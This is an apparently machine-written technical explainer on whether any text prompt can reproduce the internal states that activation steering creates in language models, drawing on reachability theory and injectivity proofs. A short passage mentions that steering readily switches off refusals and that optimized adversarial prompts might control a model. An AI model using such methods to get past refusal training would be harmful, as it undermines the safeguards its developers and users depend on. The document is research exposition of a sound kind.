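# Activation states no prompt can reach: what prompting can and cannot do to a language model

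## What prompts and steering each change inside a language model

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word and word fragment in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To write a reply, software picks one of the likely candidates, appends it to the text and runs the model again. To compute the probabilities, the model first turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, and controlling a model mostly means changing these. A prompt changes them indirectly, because the model computes them from the words the user supplies. In activation steering, someone with access to the running model adds a chosen vector to the activations without changing the text.

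Prompting and steering can often produce the same behavior, such as making a model answer in German or stop refusing certain requests. Whether a success with steering indicates that some prompt would have done the same depends on where each method enters the model's computation.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of similar layers. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, explains the design with a chatbot that is booking a flight and replies "I can do that. Morning or afternoon?" After the chatbot has written "Morning or after", the next piece should be "noon". For concrete sizes, this section uses Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta. Its parameter file is on Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

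A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are the entries in the model's vocabulary. Llama 3.2 1B has 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose the tokenizer produces "Morning", "or" and "after". The model then looks up each token in its embedding table, which holds one row of 2,048 numbers per token. At this stage, the row for "after" is the same whatever text surrounds it.

Context comes in through the layers, of which this model has 16. At each token position the model keeps a running vector of 2,048 numbers, and every layer adds to it twice. Writing r for the vector at one position:

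r′ = r + attention(r and the vectors at earlier positions)

r″ = r′ + feedforward(r′)

Both parts work on a rescaled copy of the vector, though the formulas leave out the rescaling. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name "residual stream" for this running sum. From here on, "activation" means its value at one layer and one position. The sum matters for steering because each layer adds to it, so whatever enters at layer 8 stays in it at layer 9 and beyond unless a later layer cancels it.

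Attention moves information between positions. The model multiplies the activation at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update "after", it takes the dot product of the query at "after" with the key at each position so far, including its own. It then scales these scores, exponentiates them and divides by their total to get positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. If the weights were 0.1 for "Morning", 0.1 for "or" and 0.8 for "after", the output would be 0.1 times the first value plus 0.1 times the second plus 0.8 times the third. Each layer of Llama 3.2 1B has 32 "heads" that do this in parallel. Each head has its own queries, but groups of four heads share their keys and values. Another learned matrix turns the heads' combined output back into 2,048 numbers.

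This step limits what a prompt can do in two ways. A position never draws on later positions, so words placed after a passage cannot change the passage's activations. The output is also a weighted average, so an added token can only move it towards that token's own value, by an amount that depends on the token's weight.

The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It expands the 2,048 numbers to 8,192, applies a non-linear function and shrinks the result back to 2,048. After the last layer, the model compares the activation at "after" with a row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This yields 128,256 scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. The prediction forms gradually across the layers. In Amo Alonso and Pavone's illustration, which shows more layers than Llama 3.2 1B has, the prediction is still generic at layer 8 and is essentially "noon" by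 layer 24.

Once training has fixed the weights, nothing enters this process except the tokens. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, condense it into one line for any chosen layer:

r(i) = F(r(1), …, r(i−1), s(i); Θ)

Here s(i) is the token at position i, Θ stands for all the model's weights, and F is the whole computation that produces the activation at position i from these.

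### Five places to intervene

An ordinary written prompt, or hard prompt, changes only the tokens s. If a user puts "Before work or after work?" in front of "Morning or after", the model may well shift some probability from "noon" to "work", because the new tokens add keys and values in every layer for the query at "after" to attend to. The tokens and the weights determine these keys and values, so the user can control them only by choosing which tokens to write and in what order.

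A soft prompt is a set of input vectors that need not correspond to tokens. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) placed a few vectors in front of the embedded text and trained them by gradient descent until the model did well on a task, keeping the model's weights frozen. The model processes these vectors just as it does embedded tokens, but they can lie anywhere in the embedding space, including at points that match no row of the embedding table.

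Prefix tuning (Li and Liang, 2021, *Prefix-Tuning*) also puts trainable positions before the text, but it sets the keys and values at those positions freely in every layer, whereas a soft prompt leaves the upper layers for the model to compute. When the model processes "after", it can attend to the trained keys and values as if earlier words had produced them. Li and Liang rank text prompts as the least expressive of the three methods and prefixes as the most, because each method can reproduce the effects of the one below it. Every text prompt is also a soft prompt whose vectors match rows of the embedding table, and a prefix can copy the keys and values that any soft prompt produces.

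All three methods act on "after" through attention. Steering does not. In the usual form, which Mishra and colleagues take as their definition, the software adds the same vector v, multiplied by a strength λ, to the activation at every position:

r̃(i) = F(r̃(1), …, r̃(i−1), s(i); Θ) + λv

The tilde marks steered activations. They also appear on the right-hand side because each position uses activations from earlier positions, which already include the addition. If the addition happens after layer 8, the first eight layers compute the same thing they would for that text without steering, and layer 9 receives a changed input. A prompt could hardly do that, because its extra keys and values are present from the first layer and affect the lower layers as well as the upper ones.

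The strength λ takes some trial and error. For a vector that gives a model an "evil" persona, Mishra and colleagues used a strength of 2 on a small Qwen model. The same setting turned the output of a Llama and a Gemma model into garbage, so they used 1 for those two. A negative λ pushes the activation away from the concept. The added vector can also vary with the activation. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a controller that uses the activation to estimate a feature of the text, such as sentiment. If the estimate falls outside a chosen range, the controller adds the smallest vector that brings it back; otherwise it adds nothing.

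Fine-tuning changes the weights, Θ. The trainer shows the model examples and adjusts the weights in small steps to make the wanted output more probable. This changes F, so the model may treat "Morning or after" differently without an added token or vector, and it may treat every other text differently too.

| Control | What one sets | Where it enters | Freedom in Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | tokens | the look-up in the embedding table | about 17 bits per token |
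| Soft prompt | input vectors | the input to the first layer | 2,048 numbers per vector |
| Tuned prefix | keys and values | attention, in every layer | 16,384 numbers per position |
| Steering vector | a vector and its strength | the residual stream at a chosen layer | 2,048 numbers per steered layer |
| Fine-tuning | weights | the whole computation | about 1.2 billion numbers |

### How researchers compute a steering vector

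Steering can add any vector to a model's activations, but researchers nearly always want one that represents a concept. The most common way to get one is a difference of means. Researchers collect one set of texts that shows the concept and another that does not, run both through the model, and record the activation at a fixed layer and position for each text. They then average the activations within each set and subtract the second average from the first.

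Suppose activations had two coordinates instead of 2,048, and two German texts gave (3, 1) and (5, 3) while two English texts gave (1, 2) and (3, 2). The German average is (4, 2) and the English average is (2, 2), so the steering vector is their difference, (2, 0). The texts also differ in the second coordinate, but those differences cancel in the averages, leaving only the coordinate on which German and English differ consistently. Steering an activation of (2, 5) with strength 1 moves it to (4, 5).

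Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, did this for real with Dolly, a dataset of instructions and responses. For each item Akar ran a German version of the question and answer and its English counterpart, took the activation at the second-to-last token of each, and averaged the differences over all pairs. On Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the thesis has one such vector for each of layers 12, 16, 20 and 24. (Akar had first tried Turkish, and gave it up because the models' knowledge of the language was too limited.)

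An early method, Activation Addition, subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another. This is quick, but it leaves every accidental difference between the two prompts in the vector. Its successor, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages the differences over many pairs. The prompts in a pair can also be much more alike than a sentence and its translation. In the version that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes, both prompts contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the answer at the end, which fits the target behaviour in one prompt but not in the other.

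Closely matched pairs are worth the effort because subtraction can't separate the concept from anything else that differs between the sets. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrast sets often also differ in length, syntax or answer format, which the vector may then capture. For example, a German text and its English translation usually differ in token count and word order, so an "answer in German" vector could well capture some of those differences too.

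Every activation used to compute v comes from ordinary text. Even so, r + λv may not be an activation that any text produces, just as the average of two odd numbers, such as 3 and 5, may not be odd.

### Counting the freedom

Setting an activation by steering gives the user many more options than choosing a prompt token. Picking one token out of 128,256 gives about 17 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 128,256). An activation has 2,048 continuous coordinates, which hold 32,768 bits in total when a computer rounds each one to 16 bits. By the same method, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* that a single input vector has room for roughly 1,931 tokens.

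Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much of an input vector's capacity a model can use. For each of a set of book passages, they trained one vector until the frozen model, starting from that vector, predicted at least 99% of the passage's tokens correctly. Llama-3.2-1B managed passages of up to 512 tokens, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B up to 1,568. Some of this comes from the model's own ability to predict English, so they repeated the test with strings of random words, where that ability helps little. The limits fell to 316 and 792 tokens. By their measure, the vector in this second test supplied the 1B model with about 2,300 bits. That is 7% of the vector's nominal capacity, but well over a hundred times what one token from the vocabulary can carry.

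The other methods have more adjustable numbers. A five-vector soft prompt for Llama 3.2 1B has 10,240. For the largest model that Lester and colleagues used, a soft prompt of the same length has 20,480, compared with 11 billion weights in a fine-tuned copy. Li and Liang trained prefixes of about 250,000 numbers for a version of GPT-2 with 345 million weights. A long prefix holds many more numbers than a steering vector, but it affects the word "after" only through attention, while the steering vector changes the activation at that word directly.

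Hard prompts carry only 17 bits per token, but they can be long. Llama 3.2 1B accepts up to 131,072 tokens, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. A prompt of that length carries about 2.2 million bits, nearly 70 times what a single 16-bit activation can hold, so by that count there are more than enough prompts to match every possible activation. But if the coordinates are treated as real numbers, the space of activations is continuous while the set of possible prompts is finite, so almost no point in that space has a matching prompt.

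Neither count shows whether a prompt can match a steered activation. There may be enough prompts, but the weights could map them all to the same few regions of the space. The argument from real numbers does not rule out a prompt that comes so close to a given point that the difference has no effect. Steering also changes the activation at every position, so a prompt that imitates it would have to match a whole series of activations.

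Is there a prompt for every activation state that steering can produce, and does it matter if there is not? Safety researchers often take the ease with which steering switches off a model's refusals as evidence that its safety training is brittle, but most users of commercial models can only type. If no prompt can produce the steered activations, that evidence may bear mainly on people who have the weights. However, a prompt might lead the model to the same answer through quite different activations, in which case being unable to produce the steered ones would protect nobody. "Reachable" has several meanings, and a state whose activations no prompt can reproduce may still give an answer that a prompt can elicit.

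## Four meanings of "reachable"

In control theory, a state is reachable if some permitted input takes the system there from its starting state. Applying this definition to a language model requires deciding what counts as its state, which inputs are permitted, and how close the model must get to a state to count as reaching it. Depending on those choices, "a prompt can reach nearly anything" and "no prompt can reach this" may both be true of the same model.

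### The model as a control system

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the text itself as the state. At time t, the state x(t) is the list of all tokens so far. The input u(t) is either one token from the vocabulary or nothing, written ∅. At each step the list grows by one token:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), if u(t) is a token

x(t+1) = x(t) + x′, if u(t) = ∅

The plus sign means "append", and x′ is a token that the model picks using its own probabilities. A readout then returns the latest r tokens as the output. Suppose the chatbot has written "Morning or after". If the user types nothing, the model appends "noon", and a readout with r = 1 returns "noon". If the user types "wards", that token is appended instead, and the model adds no token of its own at that step.

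Control theory developed around machines such as aircraft, whose state is a fixed set of continuous quantities like speed and pitch. The pilot's input and the air affect these quantities at the same time. A language model's state is a list of discrete tokens that grows at every step, and each new token comes from either the user or the model.

Under these rules a user could "reach" any output by typing it, so Bhargava and colleagues require the model to write the r output tokens itself, immediately after the text it receives. That text is a prompt u, which the user chooses, followed by a starting text x₀, which the user can't change. They also assume the model always picks its most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same output.

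This definition does not include activations. Steering isn't an input to the system either, because it doesn't edit the text. We need a different choice of state to ask whether a prompt can reproduce a steered activation. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe four possible states in the same model: the vectors along the token positions, the activations as they pass from layer to layer, the text as it grows token by token, and the conversation as it grows exchange by exchange. In their account, steering acts on the activations between layers, while a user's prompts act on the conversation.

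The survey *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) classifies prompting as feedforward control, which sets the input in advance, and steering as state feedback, which responds to the current state. The term "state feedback" fits Amo Alonso and Pavone's sentiment controller better than it fits ordinary steering, which adds a fixed vector. The survey also notes that steering lacks a formal theory of reachability.

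### Whether gibberish counts

The earlier *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed-length state made up of the most recent C tokens, with the oldest dropping out as each new one arrives. It considers only meaningful sentences, which it defines as text found on the internet plus whatever one can build by combining and completing such text. A "meaning" is a set of sentences that some classifier treats as equivalent, which might include both "The flight is full" and "There are no seats left on the flight." The paper calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, there is a starting input from which the model produces that sentence with probability close to one.

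Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings, so a skilled adversary could steer it to any meaning. But they assume much of this conclusion. Their formal definition of a well-trained model requires its likely sentences to be meaningful, which doesn't guarantee that every meaningful sentence is likely. So they also postulate that the model's map from one state to the next is surjective over meaningful sentences, meaning that every such sentence can be reached from some input.

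They also prove that the last few tokens can be controlled if, whatever the rest of the context, changing the token at one particular position is enough to produce any possible next token. This condition is demanding because, in a real conversation, changing one word often leaves the most probable next word the same.

Bhargava and colleagues object that this restriction removes unusual inputs and outputs from the analysis, which they think makes the results hard to apply. They therefore allow any string of tokens. Soatto and colleagues partly concede the point, writing that a bot fed gibberish is operating out of distribution, where one can't predict what it will reach. Allowing any string seems the better choice for inputs, at least if attackers are the worry, because a search program may find a meaningless string that works. Restricting the outputs matters much less, since hardly anyone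 wants a model to produce gibberish.

### A toy model with nine states

It is easier to compare the meanings of "reachable" on a model small enough to list in full. Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C. The user types one prompt token in front of one token of fixed text, and the model computes a two-number activation at the text token:

r = ½ e(prompt) + e(text), with e(A) = (1, 0), e(B) = (0, 1) and e(C) = (0, 0)

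The model then outputs the token with the highest score. The score of A is the first number in r, the score of B is the second, and the score of C is always 0.2. This gives nine possible activations, each shown with its output:

| | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (1.5, 0) → A | (0.5, 1) → B | (0.5, 0) → A |
| Prompt B | (1, 0.5) → A | (0, 1.5) → B | (0, 0.5) → B |
| Prompt C | (1, 0) → A | (0, 1) → B | (0, 0) → C |

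Let the text be C, so that the user can reach only the three activations in the last column. With prompt C, the activation is (0, 0) and the model outputs C. Now someone with access to the activations steers this run, adding the vector v = (0.53, 0.04) at one of three strengths:

| Strength λ | Steered activation | Steered output | Nearest activation a prompt gives | Distance | Output there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
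| 0.4 | (0.212, 0.016) | A | (0, 0) | 0.21 | C |
| 1 | (0.53, 0.04) | A | (0.5, 0) | 0.05 | A |
| 2 | (1.06, 0.08) | A | (0.5, 0) | 0.57 | A |

### Matching the activation

**Exact state reachability** means that some prompt produces precisely the target activation r*:

r(u + x₀) = r* for some prompt u

All three steered activations fail this test because none of them is in the last column of the first table. Mishra and colleagues use this meaning of "reachable" when they prove that steered activations almost surely match no prompt.

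**Near state reachability** allows a margin:

‖r(u + x₀) − r*‖ ≤ ε for some prompt u

With ε = 0.1, the activation steered at strength 1 counts as reachable. Prompt A gives (0.5, 0), which differs from this target by 0.03 in one coordinate and 0.04 in the other, so the distance is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The model outputs A from both activations. So the target is not exactly reachable, but it is reachable within 0.1 and gives the same output as an activation that a prompt produces.

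Whether an activation counts as reachable then depends on the choice of ε. At strength 0.4, the nearest activation that a prompt gives is 0.21 away, and there the model outputs C instead of A. An ε of 0.3 would still count this as a match. In the toy model, 0.1 is safe because the winning score always leads by at least 0.2, and a move of 0.1 can change that lead by no more than about 0.14. A safe distance is harder to find for a real model, since the later layers may shrink or amplify a small difference. The only way to know whether a match is close enough is to check what the model does next.

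### Matching the output

Under **output reachability**, an output y is reachable from the starting text x₀ if some prompt makes the model write y, regardless of the activations. At strength 2, the steered activation is 0.57 from the nearest activation that a prompt can produce with text C, so it fails both tests on activations. But the steered model's output is A, which is reachable because a user can get it by typing prompt A.

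Bhargava and colleagues write R(x₀) for the set of all outputs reachable from x₀, and Rᵏ(x₀) for the set reachable with a prompt of at most k tokens. In the toy model with k = 1, only A is reachable from text A, only B from text B, and all three outputs from text C. They call a model "output controllable" if every possible output is reachable from every starting text, which isn't true of the toy model.

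No one can check every output from every text in a real model, so they also define a statistical version. Take a dataset D of pairs, each consisting of a starting text and a target output. The model is **k-ε controllable** on D if

Pr[ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε, for a pair (x₀, y) drawn from D

In this formula ε is a failure rate, not a distance. Pairing each of the toy model's three texts with each of its three outputs gives nine pairs. One-token prompts fail on four of them, so the model is 1-0.44 controllable on this dataset. On the three pairs whose text is C, one-token prompts never fail, so the model is 1-0 controllable. These figures therefore mean little unless the dataset is specified.

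Measurements of k-ε controllability, such as those Bhargava and colleagues made on Wikipedia text, also depend on how well the search for prompts works. Finding a prompt that works proves that an output is reachable, but a search can miss such prompts. These misses can make the measured failure rate too high, but not too low.

### Matching a score

Often a user may want a formal reply, or a short one, and many different texts would do. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a measurement h that turns the model's reply into a value, such as its length or a formality score between 0 and 1. **Reachability of a scored behaviour** means that some series of inputs leads, after t turns of conversation, to a reply with the wanted value. The "meanings" of Soatto and colleagues also fall under this sense, because any sentence in the right class will do.

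Scores have the same gaps as activations: most of the real numbers between 0 and 1 are not the formality score of any reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept a value within a tolerance γ:

|h(reply) − y| ≤ γ

If the target is a formality of one third and γ is 0.05, a reply that scores 0.30 counts.

A system designer usually wants to reach a value however the conversation began. But requiring success from every possible opening is too strict, since one awkward opening would be enough to rule out everything. Cheng and colleagues use the **α-controllable set** instead. It contains the values that are reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting texts:

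Cᵅ = { y : Pr[ y ∈ R(x₀) ] ≥ 1 − α }, for a starting text x₀ drawn at random

R(x₀) is now the set of values reachable from x₀. In the paper's example, the conversation starts with "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" or only a start-of-text marker, and the user then asks for a sentence of some length from 1 to 10. If lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, and the other lengths from fewer, then the α-controllable set for α = 0.25 is {2, 3, 5, 8}.

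One can also treat the toy model's outputs as values. A and B are each reachable from two of the three texts and C from only one, so the α-controllable set is {A, B} for α = 1/3 and empty for α = 0. This set shows which values a user can usually get, whereas k-ε controllability gives one failure rate for a whole dataset.

This last definition of "reachable" is narrower, however. Cheng and colleagues draw inputs at random from a distribution that the tester chooses, and they count a value as reachable only if at least a share p of the draws produce it. A sentence length that only one odd prompt in a million would elicit counts as unreachable. Their guarantees hold only for the chosen distribution, so an optimized string might still control a model that ordinary requests fail to control.

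### What follows from what

If a prompt exactly reproduces the whole relevant state, the model gives the same output, which gets the same score. The reverse isn't true, because two different replies can get the same score if the score is their length, and the toy model outputs A from four different activations.

The word "whole" matters more in a transformer than in the toy model. Suppose a prompt reproduces the steered activation at the last position after layer 8. Layer 9 also attends to the earlier positions, so if the activations there differ, the next token may differ too. To guarantee the same next token, the prompt must match the activations after layer 8 at every position. The match must cover every layer for the rest of the reply to stay the same, because the model also runs each new token through layers 1 to 8, and those layers attend to what they computed for the earlier tokens.

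In Bhargava and colleagues' language-model system, the readout depends only on the text so far, so a user who reaches a state also reaches its output. Reaching a particular state isn't necessary, because another state may give the same output. Bhargava and colleagues remark that state reachability is neither necessary nor sufficient for output reachability, but they are describing control systems in general, where the readout may also depend on the time and the current input.

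Proofs of impossibility carry over in the opposite direction. If no prompt can elicit a reply with a certain score, then no prompt can elicit any particular reply with that score or reproduce any complete state that leads to one. But if no prompt can reproduce a steered activation, a prompt may still easily elicit the same output, as at strength 2. Evidence that prompts can't imitate steering's effect on a model's behavior therefore has to come from the model's outputs or their scores.

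## The proof that steered activations match no prompt

Mishra and colleagues prove that a steered activation almost surely differs from every activation a prompt can produce, at any token position. The result covers exact matches, not near matches or outputs. Their proof takes one prompt at a time and shows that its activation can equal the steered one only for exceptional settings of the model's weights. They adapted the method from an earlier proof that two different prompts almost never share an activation.

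### Why two prompts do not share an activation

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that the map from a prompt to the final-layer activation at its last token is injective with probability one. The result holds if training starts from weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and takes any finite number of gradient-descent steps.

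The idea is easiest to see in a model with only two weights, a and b. Suppose this model computes the activation a² from prompt 1 and ab from prompt 2. The squared difference between the two is the collision function:

h(a, b) = (a² − ab)² = a²(a − b)²

It is zero exactly when the two prompts share an activation. In the plane of all possible weights, this happens only on the lines a = 0 and a = b. A line has no area, so weights drawn from a Gaussian land on one of these lines with probability zero.

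Nobody can draw the corresponding picture for a model with a billion weights, so Nikolaou and colleagues use the fact that a transformer is a real-analytic function of its weights. This means that near every point the function equals its Taylor series. Sums, products and exponentials are real-analytic, and so are their compositions. The non-linear function in the feed-forward part must be real-analytic too, and it was in all 18 models they checked, including versions of Llama, Qwen and GPT-2. The older ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not real-analytic.

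ReLU is zero for half of all inputs and then rises. A real-analytic function can't do that, because it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. So to show that the weights at which two prompts collide have no volume, we only need to find one setting of the weights, called a witness, at which their activations differ. In the two-weight model, a = 1 and b = 0 is a witness, because the activations are then 1 and 0. A witness doesn't have to resemble a trained model, since it is only needed to show that the difference between the activations isn't zero everywhere.

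Nikolaou and colleagues construct a witness for every pair of prompts. If the prompts end in different tokens, they set the weights of all the layers to zero, so each layer adds nothing and the last activation is just the last token's embedding. They then give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ in length, they do the same with the vectors that mark each position. The harder case is a pair like "Morning or after" and "Evening or after", which have the same length and the same last token. For these, they use one attention head that puts nearly all its weight on the first position where the prompts differ, and they give "Morning" a value that "Evening" lacks, so the activations at "after" differ. Since the context window is finite, there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and finitely many sets without volume together have no volume.

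Training could spoil this, because it doesn't pick weights at random. Minimizing θ²/2 by gradient descent with a step size of 1, for example, sends every starting value of θ to exactly 0. A step that squeezed a whole region of weights onto the collision set in the same way would make collisions likely. To rule this out, Nikolaou and colleagues look at the determinant of the step's Jacobian, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks a small volume of weights. The determinant is also real-analytic, so one witness suffices again, and they choose the model whose weights are all zero. For step size η and activations with d coordinates, their calculation gives a determinant of

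(1 − η²‖w‖²)ᵈ

where w is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary minus the distribution that training aims for. The length of w is always less than 1, so the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Apart from exceptions with no volume, then, a training step may bend and stretch the space of weights but doesn't flatten it.

They also searched for collisions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and code, which make about 5 billion pairs, and counted two activations as colliding if they were within 10⁻⁶ of each other. They found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. In a second test, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found no collisions.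 The closest pairs they inspected were snippets of code that differed only by a few line breaks at the end.

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) ran a similar search on Llama 3 and Qwen models with 100,000 texts and also found no collisions. Von Strauss says this "supports, but does not prove" injectivity, because the sample is a tiny fraction of possible prompts.

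### Adding a random vector

Mishra and colleagues put a steering vector into the collision function. Let r(i) be the activation at position i of the steered prompt, before the addition, and let r′(k) be the activation at position k of a candidate prompt. With the strength set to 1, the function becomes

g(Θ, v) = ‖r′(k) − (r(i) + v)‖²

which is zero exactly when the candidate matches the steered activation. It is real-analytic in the weights Θ and the vector v taken together. At v = 0 it turns back into the collision function for two ordinary prompts, so the old witness still works. If the initial weights and v are both random, the probability of a match is therefore zero. In the two-weight model, steering prompt 2 onto the activation of prompt 1 requires v = a² − ab. This equation describes a surface in the three-dimensional space of a, b and v, and a surface has no volume.

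The simpler argument, that a finite set of prompts can't fill a continuous space, extends to prompts of unlimited length because they are still countable, meaning they can be put in a list. For any δ > 0, we can put a ball of volume δ/2 around the activation that the first prompt produces, a ball of volume δ/4 around the second, and so on. Together the balls cover every activation that prompts can produce, and their total volume is at most δ. Since δ can be as small as we like, the set of these activations has zero volume. Mishra and colleagues call everything else in the space "holes".

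This argument can be sharpened for a single trained model with fixed weights. Steering at one layer adds λv to the activation r, where v is the steering vector and λ is the strength. Since r itself doesn't change, r + λv moves along a straight line as λ varies and passes through any given point at most once. A finite context window allows only finitely many prompts, so all but finitely many strengths give an activation that no prompt produces. This version doesn't assume random weights or real-analytic functions. But any particular strength, such as 1, could be one of the exceptions.

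### A vector computed from the model's own activations

In practice, v isn't random either. Researchers usually compute it as a difference of means, so it depends on the same weights as the activations it is meant to steer. That could in principle make a coincidence certain. Mishra and colleagues therefore write the vector as v(Θ) and treat the collision function as a function of the weights alone:

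g(Θ) = ‖r′(k) − r(i) − v(Θ)‖²

An average of real-analytic functions is real-analytic, so one witness is still enough. But the old witness is no longer guaranteed to work, because v can't be set to zero independently of the weights.

For some contrast sets there is no witness at all. In the two-weight model, suppose the positive set contains only prompt 1 and the negative set only prompt 2. Then v = a² − ab, and steering prompt 2 gives exactly the activation of prompt 1, whatever the weights are. This is why the theorem requires at least two prompts in each set. Now add a prompt with activation b² to the positive set and one with activation 0 to the negative set:

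v = (a² + b²)/2 − (ab + 0)/2

A match now requires a² − ab − b² = 0, which again holds only on two lines. For example, when a = 1 and b = 0, the steered activation is ½ and prompt 1's activation is 1.

For real transformers Mishra and colleagues make two assumptions about the contrast sets:

- The prompts in a set do not all have the same length.
- Within each set, there is no token position at which every prompt has the same token.

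The proof's witnesses show why it makes these assumptions. Suppose the layers add nothing and the activation records only the position of the last token. The steering vector could then move the activation of a steered prompt of length i exactly to that of a candidate prompt of length k only if every positive prompt had length k and every negative prompt had length i. If the activation instead records only which token comes last, a match requires every positive prompt to end in the candidate's last token and every negative prompt to end in the steered prompt's last token.

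Mishra and colleagues consider both assumptions true of all practical contrast sets. Taken literally, the second often fails, because software for chat models usually puts the same start marker before every prompt, and often the same formatting tokens after it. The proof probably still holds, because it requires less than the full assumption. If every prompt in both sets ends in the same formatting token, the vector in the last-token witness is zero, and the two activations still differ. The proof is less complete for prompts with the same length and the same last token. For these, Mishra and colleagues reuse the attention-head witness and assert, without a full calculation, that a match would violate one of the assumptions.

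### A vector chosen to force a match

Someone with access to the model could also pick a second prompt and set v to its activation minus the first prompt's. Steering the first prompt with v then reproduces the second prompt's activation. Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations still almost surely differ at the next token.

This is because steering adds the same vector at every position, so a vector chosen to produce a match at one position can't be adjusted for the next. In the two-weight model, a match at the current token requires v = a² − ab = a(a − b). If the activations one token later are a after prompt 1 and b after prompt 2, a match there requires v = a − b. Both requirements hold only if a = 1 or a = b, which are again two lines with no area.

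The theorem doesn't extend to interventions that use a different vector at each position, because the right vectors could exactly reproduce the activations of another prompt of the same length.

### How well real models fit the assumptions

"Almost surely" refers to the random draw of the initial weights. By the theorem, the probability that a training run ends in a match is zero, but nobody has checked every prompt against the particular run that produced Llama 3.2 1B. Models with collisions exist in principle. For example, if two tokens have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Mishra and colleagues expect that someone would have to set up such a model deliberately, and they know of no case. That seems fair for real-number weights.

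The theorem also assumes simpler training than developers commonly use. Nikolaou and colleagues cover plain gradient descent, with the whole dataset or with small batches. Developers commonly use the Adam optimizer, limit the size of large gradients and do part of the arithmetic at low precision. Von Strauss extends the result to Adam, again for real-number weights. Neither proof covers gradient limits or low-precision updates, because these can send a whole region of weights to the same point.

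A more specific gap concerns word order. The witnesses in both papers encode position as GPT-2 does, by adding a separate trained vector for each position to the token's embedding. But many modern models use rotary position embeddings, as *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, and so do all three models on which Mishra and colleagues tested steering. The rotary scheme leaves the token embeddings unchanged and affects only the scores between queries and keys, through the distance between two tokens, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024).

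This matters for a prompt that repeats one token, such as "A A" in a rotary model without a start marker. Both positions begin with the same embedding, so they have the same value in the first layer. A weighted average of two equal values is that same value, whatever the attention weights, so both positions leave the layer with the activation that "A" alone would have. The same happens in every later layer. "A" and "A A" therefore collide for all settings of the model's parameters, and no witness can exist.

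A start marker makes the positions distinguishable. For instance, a head that attends equally to all positions gives position n exactly 1/n of the marker's value. The theorem can probably be repaired for rotary models that always use a marker, but the published witnesses don't repair it.

### A nudge too small to matter

The theorems put no lower limit on the size of the steering vector. If a vector makes a model answer in German at strength 1, applying it at a strength of one billionth will, in exact arithmetic, still almost surely give an activation that no prompt produces. But the model will keep answering in English, because the later layers respond continuously to their input and such a tiny change can't alter which token is most probable.

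Another theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that their inversion algorithm, SipIt, still recovers the original prompt if such a nudge is small enough. Given the text so far, each possible next token would produce its own activation. The nudge at every position must be less than half the smallest distance between any two of these activations. Activations that no prompt can produce can therefore still identify the prompt the user typed.

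Unreachability alone therefore can't explain why steering changes behavior, since steered activations are also unreachable when behavior stays the same. The explanation would have to involve how far steered activations are from those that prompts can produce, which the countability argument doesn't address. Fractions are also countable and have zero total length on the number line, yet every real number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how close prompts can come to steered activations.

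### Counting with 16-bit numbers

The proofs treat activations as real numbers, but computers round them. Mishra and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover quantization, which stores numbers with few bits. Rounding undermines the central step of the argument. In the two-weight model, the line a = b has no area, but if a computer draws a and b from a finite list of values, they will sometimes be equal.

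How much this matters in practice depends on what is rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits. Von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

At 16-bit precision, an activation in Llama 3.2 1B has as many bits as about 1,931 tokens, as Kuratov and colleagues calculated for an input vector of the same size. There are therefore more prompts of 1,932 tokens than activations the computer can represent at one position, so at least two of these prompts must share an activation. Since the model accepts far longer prompts, injectivity at a single position can't hold for its full range of prompts, even though no search has found a collision at this precision. Neither Nikolaou and colleagues nor Mishra and colleagues make this argument.

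So counting alone can't rule out that some long prompt matches a steered activation at one position, though the extra prompts may only repeat activations that other prompts already produce. There is some evidence for this. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the last-token activations of two different sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, until the computer stores them as the same numbers. Von Strauss also found that the pairs hardest to separate get closer together in longer contexts.

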